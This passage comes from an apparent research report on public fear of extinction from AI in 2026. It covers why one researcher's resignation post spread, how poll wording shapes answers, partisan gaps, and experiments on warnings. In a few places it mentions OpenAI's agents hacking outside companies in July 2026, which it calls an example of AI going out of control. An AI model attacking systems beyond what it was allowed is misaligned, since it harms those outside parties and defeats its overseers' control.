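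Sharma's post fits this explanation less well. Polls turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter. If that anger drove sharing, Sharma should have had an advantage over Leike, but his post drew about a sixth as many views. But Leike was better known, and the anger may have taken a few more months to spread beyond the affected towns.

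Most people who dislike data centers are worried about electricity bills and land use, not extinction. They may have shared Coxon's post because it accused companies they already disliked. Researchers could test this by checking whether the post spread faster in counties with a data center dispute than in similar counties without one.

### Confirmation by insiders

Companies can portray someone who resigns as disgruntled or poorly informed, but that is harder when the person in charge of the work agrees. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation because former employees had made such claims before. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive." Jones cited Hubinger, which suggests that Hubinger's reply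 mattered to at least one politician.

Hubinger's reply was easy to quote in a headline because it gave a probability and a date and admitted that his company had no plan. His rank alone can't explain why the resignation spread so far, because more senior people, including his own chief executive, had warned of extinction in the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which gave no probability or date. Leike had some corroboration too, because Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same month amid disputes over safety.

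The post's spread may also have prompted colleagues to comment, since they have more reason to do so when a post is already spreading, and reporters have more reason to notice when they do. Hourly view counts from before and after Hubinger's reply would help show whether the reply sped up the spread, although other publicity that evening could also have raised the counts.

### The incidents of summer 2026

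Forlini and her editor thought the Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example of AI going out of control. In his thread, Coxon called it a warning shot. Leike and Sharma had no such example, so their readers had to imagine how an AI system might act against its makers' wishes.

The July letter weakens this explanation. It appeared only a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so if the attack had been the main cause, the letter should have benefited more than a resignation seven weeks later. The message may explain the difference, since the letter left out extinction, whereas Coxon said that AI could kill everyone and gave up his job. Lambert (2026) makes a similar point in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, calling fear the simplest story and the hardest to look away from.

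Other news added to the alarm that week. On the day Coxon resigned, people on X were discussing an OpenAI system of 10,000 agents that had reportedly solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. Josh of Arc notes that the actual result was narrower, but the early reports probably made talk of superintelligence seem less far-fetched. In Britain, Gaydio reported Hubinger's warning alongside a Financial Times story that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the government's testers before release.

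### Luck and publicity

As in the threshold and cascade models, small accidents at the start can determine whether a post spreads. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post may have spread when similar ones had not because the right accounts shared it early.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much luck could explain. Suppose that one resignation post in ten gets at least ten times a minimum number of views, one in a hundred gets at least a hundred times the minimum, and so on. The most viewed post then has a 1/28 chance, or about 4 percent, of getting at least 28 times as many views as the runner-up, however many posts there are. If reach is more unequal, so that one post in ten gets at least a hundred times the minimum, the chance is 1/√28, or about 19 percent.

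Luck alone is a somewhat unlikely explanation, but not an absurd one, because nobody has measured how widely the reach of such posts varies. Writers also chose the earlier cases for comparison after Coxon's post had taken off, and anyone who looks back from a great success will find similar attempts that failed.

Planning also helped. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told advocacy groups beforehand and asked them to share the post. *The Birth of a Panic* (Thorne, 2026) presents the episode as an orchestrated panic, with legislation ready in advance.

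Sanders and Sobel had bills underway, but campaigners had been lobbying for such measures for years. Lambert calls the episode opportunistic media coordination rather than a mass political campaign, and thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far. Publicity can't guarantee that kind of spread, as the small theater audience for *The AI Doc* showed that spring.

### Was it marketing?

*Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) argues that the technology industry, for its own purposes, persuaded the press to panic. On this view, extinction warnings raise a company's value by making its product sound powerful, and they invite regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it clearly stood to gain if its models seemed powerful.

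Coxon's main reply was that he had nothing to gain. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have become his to keep. But he still had a financial stake in the industry through his equity in OpenAI. Axios' journalists responded to the charge by saying that they had spent months talking with dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. They also acknowledged that outsiders could not verify the warnings.

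Hubinger's reply would have been a strange advertisement, because prospective investors would read in it that the company had no plan for controlling the technology it was racing to build. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Anthropic responded by pointing to its safety tests and its policy on when to slow down. The charge that such warnings are marketing is more plausible as a claim about who benefits, since employees can be sincere while their warnings also help their employer win the rules it wants.

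Lambert defends Coxon's sincerity but doubts his judgment. He thinks people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work in an atmosphere of almost religious intensity that distorts their forecasts. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats seriously. If he is right, the colleagues' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they work in the same atmosphere.

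Other critics objected that Coxon had disclosed nothing new. Forlini reports that the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and that Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had not blown the whistle on either company. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would have to if the race continued.

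That objection matters more for his claim that the companies were acting irresponsibly than for his claim about what AI researchers believe. Hubinger and Marks could confirm what researchers believe by describing their own views and those of their colleagues. To judge whether the companies were acting irresponsibly, regulators would need internal records of, for example, skipped safety tests or warnings that managers overruled.

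## How many people fear that AI could end humanity?

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who feared extinction from AI ranged from 27 to 73 percent. The lowest figure is from an early-summer survey by the online magazine The Argument, published in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). A Politico poll found 63 percent, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The highest figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September.

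| | The Argument | Politico | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | How concerned people are that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" |
| Sample | 3,008 registered voters | 2,064 adults, online | Adults nationwide |
| Date | May 29–June 3 | September 13–15 | Published September 30 |
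| Answers | 27% likely | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Headline figure | 27% | 63% | 73% |

Sampling error is far too small to explain a 46-point range. The Politico poll, for example, has a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Much of the range comes from how many answers each headline figure combines. Politico's 63 percent includes people who saw a "moderate" risk, and Quinnipiac's 73 percent includes people who were "somewhat" concerned. Counting only the stronger answers gives 37 percent for Politico and 38 percent for Quinnipiac, both within 11 points of The Argument's figure.

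The two September polls also found similar shares of people who dismiss the danger. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22 percent of Politico's respondents saw a very small risk or none. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The headlines differ mainly because of how the people in between are counted.

Some of the remaining 11 points may be real change, because The Argument's survey came before OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July and before Coxon's posts. Surveying only registered voters may also have lowered its figure slightly, since young adults are less likely to register and, at least in 2023, were more worried about extinction.

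### How wording changes the answer

In April 2023 YouGov polled 1,000 American citizens and found that 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, while 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely. That gap is small, given that people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire. In the same poll, 62 percent thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about one.

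Answers depend more on how likely the danger has to be, and by when. The same month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, surveyed 2,444 American adults to try to replicate and extend YouGov's work. It estimated that 22 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 percent within 10 years. Half as many people agreed when the question included a deadline and used "moderately" instead of "somewhat." The 22 percent is fairly close to The Argument's 27 percent three years later, so belief in this stronger version of the claim may not have grown much.

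Quinnipiac's wording made it easy to express concern, because even a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can reasonably be concerned that future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. In a 2023 YouGov survey with similar wording, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to a Florida radio station's report, WIOD's *Poll* (2023). The 73 percent in September 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Coxon's warning changed many minds.

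Politico's question is ambiguous in a different way. Some of the 17 percent who called the risk "almost certain" may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while others may have meant only that it almost certainly could.

People asked about threats to human survival may also have different threats in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon could be among the 73 percent without sharing Evan Hubinger's fear of superintelligence that nobody knows how to align. Still, many people worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

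Naming a danger also raises concern about it. In an April 2023 survey, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, and 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the survey, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about extinction in general, so at least 23 percent of respondents gave conflicting answers.

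YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it. A simpler explanation is that a named danger is easier to picture. For AI, the difference was only 3 points (46 versus 43 percent), but the real effect could be larger, because many of the 43 percent may have been thinking of other dangers.

Some people agree with whatever a pollster suggests, out of politeness or to finish sooner. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It is closely related to the demand effect, in which respondents change their answers to fit what they guess the researcher wants.

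YouGov's survey gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it asked about nine possible causes of extinction. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine. If those one in ten would have agreed to anything, excluding them lowers the share concerned about AI from 46 percent to 40 percent (36 of the remaining 90). That is a small reduction, and it may still be too large, because some of the people excluded were probably just anxious.

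The order of the questions made little difference. YouGov's first poll that month, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), asked about extinction after two other questions about AI. The first was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the second quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity." After people criticized this on social media, YouGov dropped the first question and asked the second after the extinction question in a second version. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race, and 10 percent did. Both versions found 46 percent concerned.

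### The trend since 2021

Because wording matters this much, only repeated answers to the same question can show a trend. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that such data on AI is rare. For extinction, the most useful series comes from YouGov, which asks how concerned people are that AI will end the human race.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
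|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 43% |
| March 14–18, 2024 | 39% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% |

The fall from 46 to 36 percent is much larger than sampling error. At first, the change was mostly a rise in the share of people who were not at all concerned, which YouGov found went from 17 percent in April 2023 to 23 percent in November. The share who were very concerned barely changed over those months, but by March 2024 it had also dropped, from 18 to 15 percent, according to YouGov (2024).

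The recovery is less certain. YouGov found little change between December 2024 and March 2025, then reported a rise from 37 to 43 percent by late June (YouGov 2025). If each poll has a margin of error of 4 points, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is only just smaller than the 6-point rise.

Concern was lowest when leaders had mostly stopped talking about extinction, between Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in 2024 and the months after the Paris summit of February 2025. It recovered around when *AI 2027* and Vance's comments on it appeared. This pattern fits the theory that people find a danger more plausible when they keep hearing about it.

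The recovery may also have been part of a broader turn against AI. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 to 47 percent, nearly twice the increase in concern about extinction.

Concern may also have dipped because people relaxed once chatbots became ordinary. YouGov found that the share of Americans who used AI tools at least occasionally grew from 51 to 59 percent during 2024. But in the same survey, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be concerned about extinction (49 percent) than Americans overall (36 percent).

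Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar dip on a different question. The share of Americans who believed AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a longer series on how many people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The series suggests that the largest change came before YouGov began asking about extinction.

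| Year | More concerned than excited | Adults under 30 | Adults 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Nearly all of the national rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became popular and researchers published their open letters. Concern about extinction may have jumped at the same time, but nobody can tell without a reading from 2022. YouGov's series may look fairly flat only because it starts near a peak.

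Pew's question also doesn't measure how alarmed people are, because someone slightly more concerned than excited gives the same answer as someone who is terrified. Questions about the strength of worry can pick up changes that Pew's question misses. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, although Pew's figure had stayed level.

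General worry about AI is a poor measure of fear of extinction, because the two concerns are more common in different age groups. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people 65 and over. In Pew's survey that year, older people were more worried about AI in general.

Frequent AI users show the same contrast. YouGov found in 2023 that 63 percent of them were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of people who never used AI tools. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in the summer of 2026, only 29 percent of heavy users expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative, compared with 54 percent of nonusers. The two surveys are three years apart, and age may explain some of the difference between users and nonusers because young people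 use AI more. Still, many people find AI useful and also worry that it could end humanity.

### Did opinion change after September 8, 2026?

If Coxon's post changed many minds, answers to poll questions asked both before and after it should have shifted. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55 percent expected more harm, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53 percent did.

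If each of those polls has a margin of error of about 3 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 4, so a real rise of more than about 2 points is unlikely. The question can detect changes in mood, since the March figure was 11 points higher than the one from April 2025. On this measure, Americans had turned against AI well before Coxon resigned.

Concern could have fallen over the summer and recovered in September, and the two polls would have missed the effect. A survey by the Annenberg center at the University of Pennsylvania makes that less likely. The center interviewed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Across its full samples, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 42 to 40 percent, well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent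 in the same period, so the survey could detect a large shift.

In the Annenberg interviews, people's expectations about AI's impact on the country were about as consistent as their reports of how often they used AI. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.64 for expected impact and 0.66 for use, where 1 would mean that the first answers perfectly predicted the second. This consistency counts against a strong version of Zaller's theory that people assemble their answers from whatever is on their minds, although beliefs about extinction may be less stable because most people seldom think about it.

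YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a later survey, conducted for The Economist on September 18–21. Its title points to a rise in concern that Quinnipiac's question did not detect. Both findings could be right, because someone who becomes afraid that AI will kill everyone within a decade may still expect it to do more good than harm in everyday life, which is what Quinnipiac asked about.

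The evidence for a large, immediate change in opinion is therefore weak. The best test would be to compare answers to YouGov's extinction question from just before September 8 and a few weeks later. A third round of Annenberg interviews would also help, because the center questions the same people each time and could detect an average shift of about 4 points.

Anger about AI had also been growing before September. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. That fits Lichtenberg's view that the public was ready to hear bad news about AI companies.

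### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42 and 45 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their increase alone would add nearly 5 points to the national figure.

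Other polls help show when the split emerged. The gap in this table is the figure for Democrats, liberals or Kamala Harris's 2024 voters minus the figure for Republicans, conservatives or Trump's voters.

| Date | Answer | Left | Right | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | −3 | WIOD |
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 | YouGov |
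| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 | YouGov |
| February–March 2026 | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 | Annenberg |
| June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 | Annenberg |
| September 13–15, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 | The Express Tribune |
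| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 | YouGov |
| September 18–21, 2026 | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |

Most of the rows come from different questions, so the table can't show the size of the gap from month to month. Liberals and conservatives also tend to differ more than Democrats and Republicans do, because both parties include moderates. Still, it is fairly clear that a modest gap had opened by early 2026. There was no meaningful gap in 2023, and in October 2025 Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on psychology and reasoning, still found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

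Cues from political elites probably explain part of this. Under Zaller's model, President Trump's opposition to new rules should divide the parties over regulation before it divides them over the danger. In Annenberg's summer survey, the parties were 22 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 5 points apart on whether AI would have a negative impact. That fits the model, but Republicans are generally warier of regulation and might have answered the same way without any cue about AI.

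The model fits Trump's voters less well. Trump said on September 10 that he was not concerned about extinction, and a few days later 60 percent of his 2024 voters told Politico's pollster that the risk was at least moderate. They were also as likely as Harris voters to call it "almost certain," Landymore reports. A few days may be too short for a cue to reach people who rarely follow politics, so a poll later in the fall would be a fairer test.

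Conservatives' concern also didn't fall over the three years, though it should have if they were simply adopting the president's view. His influence may have prevented a rise like the one among liberals. But the figures would look the same if conservatives had ignored the subject.

Liberals did change, but they may have been reacting against Trump as much as following Bernie Sanders. In late 2024, when a Democrat was still president, Rutgers found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust AI to serve the public (56 percent to 45 percent). Attitudes have since shifted along party lines, which the change of president could have caused even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

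Liberals may also have become more willing to believe the worst about AI because they disliked it for other reasons. In its February and March 2026 survey, YouGov found that 75 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, and 70 and 44 percent about its effect on economic inequality. These gaps are much wider than the one on extinction. This explanation would fit Kahan and colleagues' argument that people's worldviews shape which dangers they take seriously. But liberals had much the same worldview in 2023, when they were no more worried than conservatives, so something else must have set off the change, plausibly the data center boom.

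Age could also explain some of the gap. Liberals are younger on average than conservatives. In Pew's surveys, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, while it fell slightly among people 65 and over. To separate age from politics, pollsters would need to compare liberals and conservatives of the same age.

Britain is a useful comparison because few Britons take their political cues from American party leaders. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026, after the same series of warnings. If concern rises in both countries at once, the news is a more likely cause than anything Trump or Sanders said.

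The levels of concern in the two countries are harder to compare because the polls worded their questions differently. On September 10, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect." A Briton who puts the chance at 5 percent might well call it realistic, while an American who gives the same estimate could tell The Argument that extinction is not likely.

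## Does hearing the arguments make people more worried?

Polls and view counts can't show whether a warning changed anyone's mind, because other news may have moved opinion and many viewers were worried before they clicked. Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly choosing who sees a warning and comparing their opinions with those of people who don't see it.

Since late 2022, researchers have tested whether headlines, articles, videos and a live event make people more worried, though not always with a comparison group. In most of these studies, people gave somewhat more worried answers immediately afterward. Researchers know much less about how long the change lasts, or how much of it is a real change of mind.

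### Headlines and articles with a control group

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test, three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

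People who saw the existential headlines rated AI's capability to cause catastrophe higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the difference was 0.31 points. That difference is smaller relative to the length of the scale, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

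The evidence is weaker because the researchers tested so many hypotheses. They preregistered 69, meaning that they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. With a standard threshold of 5 percent, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if headlines had no effect. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, the P value for the ten-point result rose from 0.04 to 0.25. The two results on the five-point scale remained statistically significant, with corrected P values of 0.01 or less.

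The question was also ambiguous. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, which combines what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. The rise they report is in perceived capability, so readers may have found catastrophe easier to imagine without expecting one.

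*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that Johanna ran with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophe from AI: one frightening, one hopeful about efforts to reduce the danger, and one that moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised the perceived risk most. On a 7-point scale, 9 percent of its readers rated the existential risk "extremely high," compared with 2 percent of the control group. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low."

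If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people at the top of the scale compared with 6, which is hard to attribute to chance. But Johanna used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles may have affected the result. Participants also found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset the fear it caused. She advises caution because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

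Other researchers have found larger effects with texts that were not about extinction. In May 2024, one team had 877 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks to jobs, health care, education and privacy. Another 1,330 people read only a short definition of AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the article's readers rated AI's future effects on everyday life 0.80 points more negatively. They also rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important.

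Some of that difference may arise because the team removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article but could not remove equally careless people from the control group, which had no article to read. In an earlier survey by different researchers, a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" had almost no effect on support for developing AI, which was 55 percent among people who read the warning and 58 percent among people who saw no such message.

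More detail does not always produce more worry. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking randomly divided 403 Americans into two groups and asked both about 16 possible dangers, as Travis M. explains in *Study Report*. One group read a one-sentence definition of each danger. The other also read a longer description with examples, which for superintelligence ended with the possible end of all life on Earth. The longer descriptions did not increase concern, according to Travis M.'s summary, *What's scaring people about AI?*

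This result conflicts with Hoes and Gilardi's less than it seems to. Both groups had read that superintelligence might harm humanity, so the experiment tested the effect of extra detail, not of the warning itself. The experiment was also fairly small. If answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, a comparison of two groups of 200 has a margin of error of about 0.25 points for any one danger. Clearer Thinking could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

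### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test a common criticism of extinction warnings. Critics say speculative talk about the end of humanity draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in 2023 that focusing on hypothetical dangers "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." Richards and colleagues made a similar point.

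The argument depends on attention to AI being fixed, so that each hour a legislator spends on extinction is an hour taken from bias or fraud. But that hour might otherwise have gone to a subject unrelated to AI. A frightening story about superintelligence might also make people more suspicious of AI in general, and so more worried about its present harms.

If the critics are right about the public, people who read the existential headlines should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The results were mixed:

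| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

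Six of the seven changes were increases. The only fall was in the second experiment, where readers of existential headlines thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. This result came closer to statistical significance than the rise in worry about catastrophe on the ten-point scale, but it did not recur in the third experiment. The simple average of the two impact results is a fall of 0.16 points, less than 2 percent of the scale.

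People in all groups also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems, which is a reasonable reading of the data.

However, the experiments test only part of the criticism. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate them all highly. Legislators with limited hearings and foundations with limited budgets have to choose. A closer test would ask people to divide a fixed sum among AI problems and measure whether the existential headlines changed the split.

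Buolamwini's complaint was about money and lawmaking, which a public survey can't measure. The record from 2023 is mixed. At Britain's AI safety summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and in August the Ford Foundation had given Buolamwini's organization its largest grant yet. Neither side can show what officials and donors would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

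### Asking the same people before and after

In several studies, researchers asked people how worried they were, gave them something to read or watch, and asked again, without a control group. The Existential Risk Observatory began running such surveys in December 2022. Georgiadis's *Paper summary* covers ten of them, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading a news article or watching a video. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

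In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven news items on 350 Americans. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and their concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Yudkowsky's TIME article, which some people in his field had expected to damage their credibility, raised the estimate most.

The Observatory suggests that items from trusted outlets worked better, since those from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted, mostly did worse. But only 50 people saw each item. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the difference between two items is about 8 points, so most of the ranking could be due to chance. The items also differed in length, format and speaker.

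Support for policies rose as well. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, 39 percent of participants wanted AI laboratories to pause for six months, up from 24 percent, and 35 percent wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories did not, up from 22 percent. Participants' stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points out of 10. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A commenter noted that 74 percent of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, so the sample leaned well to the left of the country.

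Later studies used the same method with different materials. Tabi Ward led an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, who each read a short story about a harm from AI, such as a biased facial recognition system or a chemical weapon designed with AI's help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story raised concern, and that stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than versions that gave statistics. Because Ward's team assigned the versions at random, the difference between them is stronger evidence than the overall rise in concern.

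In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent an average of about three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Most of these changes were modest, and 21 percent said they were "much more concerned." The figures are higher than in the other studies partly because they are based on people's own reports of having changed. People who are asked whether a warning they just read made them more concerned can easily tell which answer the author hopes for.

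*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a trial by Hou, Hao and colleagues, shows how much results can depend on the questions asked. Between January and May, the researchers paid Americans to read about AI, mainly to learn whether describing it in human terms, such as saying it "thinks," changes readers' views. This wording made little or no immediate difference. They also gave 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, and analyzed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

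After reading the packet, participants viewed AI's impact on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect versus no effect. The evidence favored a change by about 147,000 to 1 for views of AI's social impact and by 37 to 1 for faith in safety testing. It was inconclusive on whether the packet changed views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to extinction.

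The finding on social effect is fairly solid, because participants answered the same question twice. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. Confidence in testing might have fallen simply because people tend to answer the second set more pessimistically. The 718 people who read neutral texts also answered both sets, so comparing their changes with the Doomsday group's would help show whether the different questions explain the drop.

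### An evening at Harvard

In most of these studies, paid participants read alone for a few minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) instead surveyed people who had come to hear the argument in person. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

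Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of these, 54 (61 percent) stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

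The change was largest among people who had heard little about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The simplest explanation is that newcomers had more to learn from an hour of discussion. They did not start with lower estimates than the others, so they were not just catching up with them. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone whose view had just changed might remember knowing less than they did. The fall in the experts' estimates depends on two people.

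The audience was far from typical. People chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent agreed before it began that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. If the rest did not change their minds, the average rise for the whole room was about 3 points instead of 6.

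Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and Kestin ran the discussion, so neither was a neutral judge of the event. They did publish the full breakdown, including the fall among experts, and acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. Without a control group, they could not separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of persuasion.

### What happens when people see objections

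Voters usually hear both sides of an argument. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small 2024 polls, with about 570 people in total, that show how much the other side can matter. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked people for their p(doom), showed each of them one argument that AI is dangerous, and asked again.

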